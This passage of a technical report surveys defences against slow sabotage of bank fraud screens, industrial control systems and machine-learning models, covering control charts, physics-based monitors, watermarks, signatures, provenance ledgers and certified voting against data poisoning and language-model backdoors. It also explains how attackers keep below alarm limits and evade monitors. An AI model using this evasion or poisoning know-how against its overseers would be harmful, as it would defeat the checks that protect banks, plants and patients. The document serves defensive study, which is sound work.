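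An attacker who keeps every payment at the alarm limit raises the moving baseline by $3 each time and triggers the review after ten payments. The patient attacker, who raises it by $1 each time, triggers the review after 30. An honest customer who moves to a more expensive city also triggers it, after about 27 payments. The bank then reviews that customer once, whereas a fixed baseline alone would flag about one in six of the customer's payments indefinitely.

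If the reviewer accepts the new spending and resets the fixed baseline to $130, the attacker can start again from there. Before resetting it, the reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the payment record, such as a call to the customer. A fixed baseline also fails if the attack began before the bank recorded it.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the bank runs payments with verified answers through the live screen and counts the errors. There is no 30-day wait. Suppose the bank accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test and wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from p₀ to p₁. The number of fraudulent cases it needs is

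n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

A value drawn from a bell curve is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average 5% of the time, and more than 1.282 above it 10% of the time. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the formula gives 2,070 cases, and the bank needs slightly more because misses come in whole numbers. A common shortcut gives about 1,900 because it ignores the larger variation at 12%. With 2,100 cases, a healthy screen misses 210 on average and the sabotaged one misses 252. The bank would raise the alarm at 234 misses.

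The bank needs far fewer cases if it runs the same ones every time. A deterministic screen should give a stored case the same verdict every week, so even one changed verdict needs an explanation. If an attack makes the screen miss another 2% of all frauds, a set of 114 stored fraud cases has a 90% chance of including at least one of those newly missed.

| Miss rate after the attack | Cases needed to detect it by counting misses | Cases needed to find one changed verdict |
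| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 8,000 | 230 |
| 12% | 2,100 | 114 |
| 15% | 360 | 45 |

Looking for changed verdicts doesn't work well after an approved update, which may change many verdicts at once, or with a language model whose answers vary from run to run. In those situations the bank has to count errors instead. If it uses fresh cases every week, it should expect a false alarm about once every 20 weeks.

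A test can only reveal errors on the kinds of case it contains, so it will miss a backdoor unless a case includes the trigger. The cases also go out of date as fraudsters change their methods. And an attacker who can recognise the test cases can leave their results unaltered, much as fast16 did with standard test problems. The bank should mix its test cases in with real payments and hide the list from the people who maintain the screen.

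### An older model and a human auditor

The bank could also keep last year's model unchanged, run it on every live payment without acting on its outputs, and compare them with the live model's. This takes roughly twice the computation but needs no labels. If an insider raises the live threshold from 0.80 to 0.82, the live screen stops blocking 32 payments a day, two of them fraudulent. If legitimate retraining already makes the two models differ on 100 payments a day, give or take ten, an increase of about 30 would stand out on the first day.

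The comparison becomes less useful over time because the old model gets worse as fraud changes, so the two models disagree more often even without sabotage. Replacing the old model with a newer copy brings back the moving-baseline problem. If an attacker poisons the live model slightly every month, last month's copy will hardly differ from it. Keeping copies of several ages helps, but none of them will expose false inputs, since every copy receives the same ones.

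Human auditors can investigate payments that the screen passed, but missed frauds are so rare that this is an impractical way to measure a small change in the miss rate. On an ordinary day the screen passes about 9,700 payments, ten of them fraudulent. To detect a rise from ten to 12 a day with the same error rates as before, auditors would have to investigate about 226,000 passed payments. At ten minutes each, that would take one person more than 20 years.

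Audits are much better at finding frauds that nobody reports. Suppose a ring gets two extra frauds a day through accounts under invented names. These never reach the chart of confirmed frauds. Two or three auditors investigating 100 random payments a day between them would find one of the ring's payments after about 49 days on average. They would also find an ordinary missed fraud about every ten days, but the ring's payment would look different because the account's owner doesn't exist.

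Random audits require fewer checks where errors are more common. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has called normal. Hospitals usually find errors by comparing radiologists' reports, which they can't do if no radiologist has read the image. In a hypothetical case where the error rate among the images the AI called normal rose from 1% to 2%, radiologists would need to re-read about 1,200 of them to detect the change.

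### Charting 20 groups separately

Suppose again that the attacker raises the miss rate from 10% to 50% on one type of account, where 5% of all frauds occur. A chart of all frauds takes an average of 21 days to raise an alarm, because the other frauds dilute the change. If the bank divides its frauds into 20 groups of equal size, each group has five frauds a day. A CUSUM chart for the affected group, tuned to this rise, raises an alarm after about 13 frauds, or 2.6 days. Both times exclude the 30-day wait for labels.

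The extra charts also produce more false alarms. If each of the 20 charts gives a false alarm about every 1,000 days, the bank gets one about every 50 days. It can avoid this by raising the limits until each chart's false alarm interval is 20,000 days, which brings the combined interval back to 1,000. Detection then takes about 19 frauds, or 3.8 days, which is about one day longer than with the original limits.

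The bank still needs the overall chart, because a single group's chart has too few frauds to quickly detect an attacker who raises the miss rate to 12% in every group. Detection would take about 160 days even if the bank tuned the group's chart to 12% and accepted an interval of 1,000 days. Group charts also don't help much if the bank picks the wrong groups. For example, if it divides its frauds by region and the attacker's accounts are spread evenly over the country, the miss rate rises to 12% in every region.

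### Three sensors and a vote

With two-out-of-three voting, a plant measures the same quantity with three sensors and acts on a value that at least two of them support. One simple version uses the middle reading. If the correct readings are 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, an attacker who controls one sensor can't move the middle reading outside that range, whatever false value they send. The average has no such limit, and replacing the 10.0 with 16 would raise it from 10 to 12.

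The plant has to buy, calibrate and maintain three sensors instead of one. In return, it can keep running when a sensor fails, and the reading that differs shows which one needs attention. But if an attacker controls two sensors, their false readings outvote the correct one, as happened with the two shifted meters, and the plant may replace the only accurate sensor.

### Checking readings against physics

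A plant can also check a sensor against a calculation of what it should read. The level of water in a tank follows a simple rule:

next level = last reported level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

The difference between this prediction and the next reading is the residual. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues tested such monitors on a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments (*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, 2016). In one tank, the controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1. To cause a spill, an attacker had to keep the reported level at least 0.3 metres below the real level.

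Suppose the level in the tank starts at 0.5 metres and actually rises by 20 millimetres a minute, and the sensor is read once a minute. (These rates and the alarm limits below are invented.) One monitor raises an alarm when any single residual exceeds 10 millimetres. The attacker reports a rise of 10 millimetres a minute, which keeps each residual just within the limit. Each prediction starts from the last false reading, so the errors add up. After 30 minutes the reported level is 0.8 metres and the real level is 1.1 metres.

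Now suppose the monitor is a CUSUM chart that subtracts 2 millimetres from the size of each residual, adds up what remains, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 20 millimetres. The attacker can use up the 20 millimetres once, and after that can add only 2 millimetres per reading. When the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, after about 18 minutes, the real level is only 0.86 metres.

This monitor costs little if the plant already records its flows, but someone has to build the model and keep it accurate. The plant's acidity control was harder to model than its water tank. The attacker wanted to push the pH below 5, which would damage the filter membranes and pipes. An undetected attack took less than three minutes against a linear model and more than five against the most detailed nonlinear model, so a better model only delayed the damage.

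### The largest harm without an alarm

Researchers often rate a detector by the share of attacks it catches. Urbina and colleagues started with this measure, and a CUSUM chart with their simple pH model caught every attack they tried. They then considered an attacker who knows the model, the test and the alarm limit, and adjusts the attack to stay below that limit. No detector catches these attacks, so the share caught can't show which detector is better.

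They proposed measuring harm instead, as the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker can cause without raising an alarm, for a given average time between false alarms. The designer chooses which harm to measure, such as a change in the water's pH or the amount of ruined product. One monitor is better than another if it allows less harm at the same average time between false alarms.

By this measure, tests that accumulate evidence did better than tests of single readings on the water plant, on data from a real water utility, and in simulations of an electricity grid. Most of the earlier research they surveyed had used tests of single readings. At the utility, which had more than 100 controllers, a model of two closely related signals also allowed less harm than a model of one signal, provided the attacker could alter only one of the two.

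In the grid simulation, the controllers had to keep the frequency close to 60 hertz, and the attacker altered the commands to the equipment instead of the sensor readings. A controller that responded only to the current error let the attacker hold the frequency away from 60 hertz. One that also responded to the accumulated error brought it back, although the temporary deviation could still be large. Attacks on sensors did lasting harm with either controller. Running several of the better controllers in parallel can make the grid unstable, so adding one to every generator isn't a simple fix.

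The intervals between false alarms in these experiments were very short. The pH tests covered intervals of about half a minute to two minutes, and the comparisons at the utility went up to about 17 minutes. For the water tank, Urbina and colleagues recommend a setting with a false alarm every 170 minutes, an estimate based on only eight hours of normal operation. That is about eight false alarms a day, and few operators would keep investigating that many. At longer intervals, the ranking of the tests may well hold, but an attacker could do more harm than these experiments suggest.

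This measure applies to an attacker who knows the alarm limit exactly. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the limit at random from one period to the next, so that some periods have few false alarms and others leave little room for a hidden attack. An attacker who wants to be certain of staying hidden would have to assume the strictest limit all the time and would do less damage, though one willing to risk detection might do more.

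### A watermark in the control signal

A physical model can't expose a replay if the recorded readings fit the commands the plant normally sends. Mo and Sinopoli addressed this in *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009), cited in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017). In a watermarking scheme, the controller adds small random changes to its commands, and genuine sensors pick up the plant's response. A recording contains the response to older changes, so the response to the current ones is missing.

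Suppose the controller randomly raises or lowers a valve setting at each step, which moves the pressure up or down by 0.1 units. The sensor's ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this change is too small to see in one reading. The monitor multiplies each reading's deviation from normal by +1 if the change was upward and by −1 if it was downward, then averages the results. The average is about 0.1 for genuine readings and about zero for replayed ones. It takes about 77 readings to tell them apart with the same error rates as in the known-answer test.

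The watermark reduces control performance somewhat because it constantly disturbs the plant. Halving it to 0.05 units would raise the number of readings needed from 77 to about 308. If the performance loss grows with the square of the disturbance, as control engineers often assume, halving the watermark cuts that loss to a quarter. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, developed a method for finding the best compromise between detection and performance when the operator has to learn the plant's exact properties while it runs. They proved that the method converges on the best watermark, but tested it only on a numerical example and an industrial process example, not against a real intruder. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) bases the watermark on the plant's estimated state a random time earlier.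 The paper describes this as a promising way to detect more attacks with less performance loss, though it is much harder to analyse.

A watermark doesn't expose an attacker who adds 2 to every genuine reading, because the readings still respond to the watermark's random changes. It also fails if the attacker can read those changes and calculate the response they should produce. Stuxnet controlled the equipment that ran the plant's control program, so a watermark generated on that equipment might not have helped. The operator would have needed to generate and check it somewhere else.

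### What hospitals and banks do

According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring of AI in radiology frequently relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm, which are inconsistent and often need ground truth. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* adds that many institutions have no monitoring programme they can sustain, so a model may stay in use while it gets worse unnoticed. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice but increased its monitoring only recently. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) found few published accounts of practical experience to draw on.

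Control charts are mostly a proposal in this field. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes work by Feng and colleagues, who suggest adapting statistical process control from factories and setting limits on how far a model's inputs and results may move.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is still working out what to require. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. The request asks manufacturers and hospitals what they measure after deployment and what prompts them to investigate. It lists new patient populations and changes in clinical practice among the causes of decline, but not deliberate tampering.

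Draft guidance from January 2025 would go further. Manufacturers could submit plans for collecting data, detecting changes in performance and correcting them, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The FDA had not finalised the guidance by October 2026, when Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the agency had made it a top priority for the next 12 months.

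In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its suggestions for monitoring, which are repeated benchmarking (close to a known-answer test), clinician review of sampled outputs, and performance tracking. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for better monitoring afterward. Lenz, a consultant on device regulation, is sceptical because the agency has raised this trade-off before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas might require new legal powers.

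Accepting weaker tests before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards seems risky against a covert attacker. If monitoring takes months to detect a small decline, patients are harmed in the meantime, and weaker tests give the monitor a less certain baseline. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That would make it harder for an insider at the manufacturer to recognise the test cases. Many devices also depend on a general-purpose model from another company. Manufacturers may have to monitor that model as well as their own, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

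The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", 24x7 Magazine reports.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April 2026, replaced 2011 guidance on how US banks should check their models. It describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's output with what happened, and continuing checks on whether the model still performs as expected. For the fraud screen, outcomes analysis would mean using the chart of confirmed frauds, with its 30-day wait. The guidance also mentions comparing one model with another, which could be a frozen older copy.

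The guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, so it probably covers the model that scores payments but not a list of exempt customers, even though an insider could do the same damage through that list. When a model's performance falls, the guidance suggests that banks consider adjusting or rebuilding it, which is a suitable repair for drift but not for poisoned data.

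### Checks that fail together

Adding checks helps less than it seems to if they depend on the same part. Suppose a plant takes a majority vote of three sensors, and each gives a wrong reading on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. The vote fails when at least two are wrong on the same day, which happens on about three days in a million. If 5% of each sensor's failures instead come from something that affects all three, such as a bad calibration file, that shared cause alone makes the vote fail on about 50 days in a million, around 17 times as often.

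Engineers call this common-cause failure. The redundant checks all give the same wrong answer, which makes it look more trustworthy. Because fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, engineers who repeated a calculation on one of them would have seen the same wrong result and had more reason to trust it. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should consider the same kind of risk when several models rely on common data, assumptions or methods.

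| Checks that seem independent | Part they share | What can make them agree on a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live model and frozen older model | Payment records | False data in the records |
| Overall chart and group charts | Fraud labels | Frauds that nobody reports |
| Three pressure sensors | Calibration file | One edit to the file |
| Physical model and watermark | Controller that runs both | Malware on the controller |

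Accidents only occasionally affect a shared part, but an attacker can find one and target it. The 5% in the example doesn't apply to an intruder who can edit the calibration file, because they can make all three sensors wrong at any time.

Urbina and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which an attacker controls every sensor and every actuator (the valves, pumps and other equipment that carry out commands). The attacker can then report exactly what the physical model predicts while driving the plant into a dangerous state. The residual shows only ordinary noise, so no choice of alarm limit helps. The operator needs a reading that doesn't pass through the compromised equipment, even just a gauge on the tank that someone reads in person.

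The bank's auditors can provide something similar, but only if they contact the customer or the receiving bank. An auditor who judges a payment using only the bank's own record relies on the same data as the screen. If an attacker has altered that record, the auditor will probably approve the payment too.

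## Integrity checks on data, models and computation, and recovery

An auditor using the bank's payment record needs to know whether anyone has altered it. The bank can check by comparing the record with a fingerprint it took when the payment arrived. It can check training data, model weights and code the same way, using fingerprints it took earlier.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest fingerprint is a checksum. Suppose the bank adds up all the numbers in its file of weights and stores the total. An accidental error will almost always change the total. But an insider can lower one constant by 0.13, which has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.82, then add 0.13 to a number that hardly matters, so that the total stays the same.

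A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash, and trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a 256-bit hash. Because the hash depends only on the file's contents, restoring a file's date and permissions, as former colleagues accuse a ByteDance intern of doing, would not hide a change.

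An insider who can edit the file may also be able to replace the stored hash. A digital signature makes this swap harder to hide. The signer combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. NSA and its partners want organisations to sign the original version of every dataset and whoever revises it to sign the revision.

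| Signed item | What a valid signature shows | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The records are the ones the bank signed | Someone poisoned them earlier |
| Weights | The file is the one the bank tested | The model has a backdoor |
| Code and settings | The threshold is the one the signer approved | The signer was the saboteur |

An old version of the model also keeps its valid signature, so an insider could reinstall last year's model, which misses more fraud, and still pass the check. The check would catch this only if the signed file included a version number and the servers rejected anything older than the current version.

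Large models consist of many files, so a signature has to cover all of them together. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released OpenSSF Model Signing, which creates a list of every file and its hash. The developer signs the list, and the user checks it before loading the model. The developer can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to a login and records it in a public log. A developer who watches that log can notice a signature that somebody else made in their name.

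A check on stored files also misses changes made in memory, such as fast16's edits to simulation programs and bit flips in a GPU. The bank could hash the weights in memory at intervals, since they shouldn't change while the screen is running, but malware on the same machine could falsify the hash.

### Tracing records to their source

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who changed it. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping them in a signed ledger where people can add entries but not remove them. One common design stores the hash of each entry in the next. If someone changes entry 400 of 1,000, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 401. They could rewrite everything from 401 onward, but that would change the hash of entry 1,000, and an outside auditor who had kept a copy of that hash would notice.

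The agencies want the operator to check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the operator should stop the run and audit the whole database.

Hashes also help with data from the web. Many public image datasets are only lists of addresses, and some of the domains on them have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can replace the images. According to NSA and its partners, buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. If the compiler of the list publishes a hash of each image, users can discard every download that doesn't match, although they also lose images that a website has only resized.

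A fresh crawl of the web has no original version to compare with, so the agencies suggest checking sites against each other, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker then has to control many sites instead of one.

A company that buys a finished model depends on the developer's records. The agencies want developers to certify that their training data contained no material known to be compromised. An honest developer could sign that statement about a poisoned dataset if nobody had discovered the poisoning.

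### Two people for every change

Suppose one engineer at the bank can edit the threshold, sign the settings file and delete log entries. If that engineer is the saboteur, every check described so far will pass. Separation of duties gives these powers to different people, so a saboteur has to recruit or deceive a colleague.

The bank could program its servers to accept new settings only with signatures from two of five authorised people. If every settings file also needs a new version number, the insider who raises the threshold on Fridays needs a colleague's signature each Friday and again each Monday, and such frequent requests would look suspicious. The people who maintain the screen also shouldn't control its logs or its monitoring charts.

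Requiring a second signature adds little protection if the colleague signs everything. It helps to show the approver what the change does by running last month's payments through the new settings. This would show that the screen catches 88 frauds a day instead of 90 and wrongly blocks 30 fewer customers. The approver might still agree, since an honest manager could accept that trade-off, but the bank would have a record of who asked for the change and what they knew.

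The usual argument against this rule is that an engineer alone at night may have to act at once in an emergency. The bank could let one person make a temporary change that reverses itself after, say, 12 hours unless a second person approves it.

### Repeating the computation elsewhere

Signed data and signed code can still give a wrong result if the computer miscalculates. To test for this, the bank can repeat some of the screen's decisions on a separate system and compare the scores. The second system should have its own network and administrators, so that malware like fast16 is less likely to reach it. Its software should come directly from the original suppliers.

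Using a different make of processor makes the check more independent, but it may round numbers differently. The bank therefore has to tolerate discrepancies, which are usually tiny for a single score. Lowering the constant by 0.13 would move a score of 0.80 to about 0.78, a change far larger than any sensible tolerance.

Training is harder to repeat. Rounding differences build up over millions of steps, so two untampered runs on different hardware can end with noticeably different weights. If the bank uses the same kind of hardware and fixes the order of the data, the random numbers and the order of the arithmetic, a second run should produce an identical file, which the bank can check by comparing two hashes.

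Repeating the whole training run doubles the computation. The bank can use less by saving the model at 100 points during training, then choosing ten of the stretches between them at random and repeating only those. If an attacker tampered with 20 of the 100 stretches, the bank has about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of them, but the chance falls to 10% if the attacker tampered with only one.

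Recomputation doesn't help against data poisoning, because the same poisoned records produce the same poisoned model. It can also reproduce a backdoor planted through the choice of random numbers, like the one Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable. To rule that out, the bank has to choose the random numbers itself.

### Filtering data that was bad from the start

If the data was already poisoned when the bank signed it, the bank has to find the bad records or limit their influence. The NSA and its partners recommend using anomaly detectors and other filters before every training run, but they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" for large models and decline to prescribe a method.

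How well filters detect poisoned data depends heavily on whether it looks odd. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes undisguised poisoned text, all of which an ordinary program for rating text quality marked as low quality. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that read like normal training data. Most configurations found none of them, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1.

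*TraceGuard* (2026) reports that a new filter for pairs of images and text found at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 poisoned datasets, while three rival filters found 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average. The filter's own developers made the comparison, and an attacker who had studied the filter might do better against it.

How much these percentages matter depends on how much poison the attacker needs. Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned documents, as the backdoors of Souly and colleagues did, and the filter removes poison at random. The attacker then has to plant 2,500 documents if the filter finds 90% of them, or about 470 if it finds 46.9%. So even a good filter may only multiply the attacker's work by ten. The filters worked on images and captions, while the backdoors were in text, so these numbers are only illustrative.

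The strongest negative result comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), in which poisoned fine-tuning data survived all 11 defences tested, including a filter that used knowledge of how the attack worked. In most of the tests the entire dataset was poisoned, which few attackers could arrange, and the attack weakened as the share of poisoned data fell. Draganov and colleagues conclude that operators should supplement any filtering with provenance records and audits of the finished model.

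NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. This works for the bearing model, but it looks weak against backdoors like the ones Souly and colleagues studied, where the amount of clean text hardly mattered.

### A vote of 1,000 models

Filters such as BayesClean are designed to recognise bad records. Another approach is to assume that some will get through and prove a limit on how much they can affect predictions. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts and train one model on each. The models then vote on each new case, and the answer with the most votes is used.

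A hash of each record determines its slice, so tampering with one record cannot move another to a different slice. Adding or removing a record therefore affects only one slice and the model trained on it. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single bad record gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a case, with 700 for one answer, 200 for the runner-up and 100 for others. The attacker does best by turning votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up, since each one narrows the gap by two. After 250 such changes the vote is tied at 450. The number of added or removed records that cannot change the answer is

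(votes for winner − votes for runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 if it doesn't. Here that gives 250 records, or 249 if the runner-up wins ties. Altering a record counts as removing one and adding another, so the limit is about 125 altered records.

This number is a certificate for one answer. It holds for any poison, however well disguised, and the bank doesn't need to know whether there is any. But the certified answer can still be wrong, because clean models make mistakes too. Certificates are weakest when the vote is close, and those are the cases a covert attacker would want to target. If the vote on a borderline payment is 510 to 490, ten poisoned records may be enough to tie it.

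The method reduces accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). In the table, the certificate is the number of records that could be added or removed while the vote stayed correct for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Certificate | Total training time, one GPU |
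| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None | 5 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |

With 1,000 models, each one was trained on about 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs and was right only 23% of the time. The models' combined vote was right less than half the time, so the method could not certify even half of the images against any attack.

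A second version works far better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model learns general features from all the unlabeled images, but uses only the labels from its own slice. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.02% accuracy and could withstand 392 changed labels. This version suits a case where an insider marks frauds as legitimate, provided the payment records have not been altered.

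Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the original method on 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 52.53% with one model to 35.92% with three and 18.29% with 16. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models guarantees an answer against changes to at most eight training records. Because Wang and Feizi made the models narrower as the number grew, training time fell from 5.3 hours for one model to 2.9 hours for 16, but answering took up to eight times as long.

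In practice, voting protects against more poisoned data than the proof guarantees. When Wang and Feizi planted 32 images with a large trigger, the backdoor worked 70% of the time on a single model and 23% of the time when 16 models voted. With 3,843 such images, it worked almost every time in both cases.

A later variant, Temporal Aggregation, trains each model on data from a different period. It gives certificates against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough. It therefore protects much better against a short burst of poisoning than against an attacker who adds a little poisoned data every month for years.

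Better voting schemes may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can beat this one by more than a constant factor if the models learn as much as possible from each record. That is still a conjecture, and a constant factor could be large in practice.

### Certificates for language models

Voting is hard to apply to generated text because changing one word changes everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the method to models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of choosing a software tool into 500 slices of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison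 at least 249 examples to change the tool call, which is almost the most that 500 votes can certify.

Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. A company with 500 GPUs could run them all at once.

Free text was harder to certify. Ordinary voting among 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers could guarantee, on average, that about the first six tokens would not change if an attacker poisoned one example. With nine poisoned examples, it could guarantee only half a token or less. It is easier to certify that an attacker can't make the models produce one particular harmful text, and Ghitu and Wicker designed their method mainly for that.

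These certificates cover only fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in all of them, and they could all vote for the same wrong answer. Splitting the pretraining text instead would leave each model with a five-hundredth of it, and a language model trained on so little text would probably perform poorly.

NSA and its partners also recommend combining several models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This protection depends on the models having different training data, since models trained on the same poisoned records can all learn the same backdoor.

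### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The data security guidance from NSA and its partners covers both theft and tampering. Of its ten general practices, provenance tracking, hashes and signatures are the most directly relevant to sabotage, while encryption and secure deletion mainly protect secrets.

Seven months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as a plant's pumps and valves. The agencies advise operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs, define a known good state, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. They also recommend sending data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent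 access to that network.

CISA and its partners also want staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, and to keep the skills needed to run the plant by hand. Langner thought staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges changing speed.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. This includes, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article sets no figures, so developers have to decide how small a decline their monitoring should detect.

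The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". An employee with a valid login may not fit that description, but the duty to keep the system accurate applies no matter who causes the decline.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The list includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the bank's screen.

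| Control | Recommended or required by | Main use | Value against slow sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed data and provenance ledger | NSA | Tampering | Exposes changes made after signing |
| Filtering before each training run | NSA | Poisoning | Removes poison that looks unusual |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | CISA | Errors and tampering | Lets investigators repeat old decisions |
| Encryption of stored data | NSA, CISA | Theft | Little, if the saboteur has the key |
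| Secure deletion of old drives | NSA | Theft | None, and it may destroy clean versions |
| Return to control without AI | CISA | Outage | None until performance falls below the threshold |
| Backups | CISA, Article 15 | Outage | Depends on having one from before the attack |

### Finding the last clean version

The newest backup is usually the best one to restore after an outage because it loses the least work, but after slow sabotage it probably contains the damage. Backup software copies a poisoned model as accurately as a sound one, and the copy's hash will match. CISA and its partners advise operators to define a known good state so that they know when to restore from a backup, but operators also need to know that the backup dates from that state.

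The longer an attack lasts before the alarm, the further back the bank has to go and the more decisions it has to review. The table uses the average delays for the bank's charts, including the 30-day wait for confirmed frauds.

| Miss rate | Time to alarm | Payments decided by then | Extra missed frauds | Payments per extra missed fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 hour | 420 | 4 | 100 |
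| 12% | 51 days | 510,000 | 101 | 5,000 |
| 11% | 87 days | 870,000 | 87 | 10,000 |
| 10.3% | 273 days | 2,730,000 | 82 | 33,000 |

If the bank deletes backups after 90 days, it will usually still have a clean one when it detects the rise to 12%. By the time it detects the rise to 10.3%, every remaining backup will typically have been made after the attack began. The bank can avoid this by keeping one backup a month for several years, on storage that nobody can overwrite and that the screen's engineers don't control.

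Investigators can find the last good version among 12 monthly versions with four tests, provided the test reliably distinguishes good from bad. They test a version from the middle, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. But the test becomes unreliable when the versions differ only slightly. By the formula for known-answer tests, distinguishing a miss rate of 12% from 10% takes about 2,100 fraud cases, while distinguishing 10.3% from 10% takes about 87,000, more than the bank sees in two years. Drift also makes the results harder to interpret, since an old version may do badly on recent fraud simply because fraud has changed since it was trained.

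A version that passes testing may not be clean. A backdoor doesn't show in the test score, and the attacker may have planted it long before the first suspicious payment. In that case, investigators have to rely on provenance records. If these show that the bad data came from one vendor and first arrived in March, the last clean version is from before March, even if the April versions passed.

### Retraining and reviewing past decisions

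The bank can run the last clean version while it trains a new one, but an old clean version may miss more fraud than the sabotaged model. Suppose new kinds of fraud raise the miss rate of an unmaintained model by half a percentage point a month. A clean version from before the 51-day attack would now miss about 11%, compared with 12% for the sabotaged model. A clean version from before the 273-day attack would miss about 14.5%, compared with 10.3% for the sabotaged model. If the damage was a slight general decline, the bank might reasonably leave the sabotaged model running for a few weeks with extra checks, but it would be reckless to do that if the model had a backdoor.

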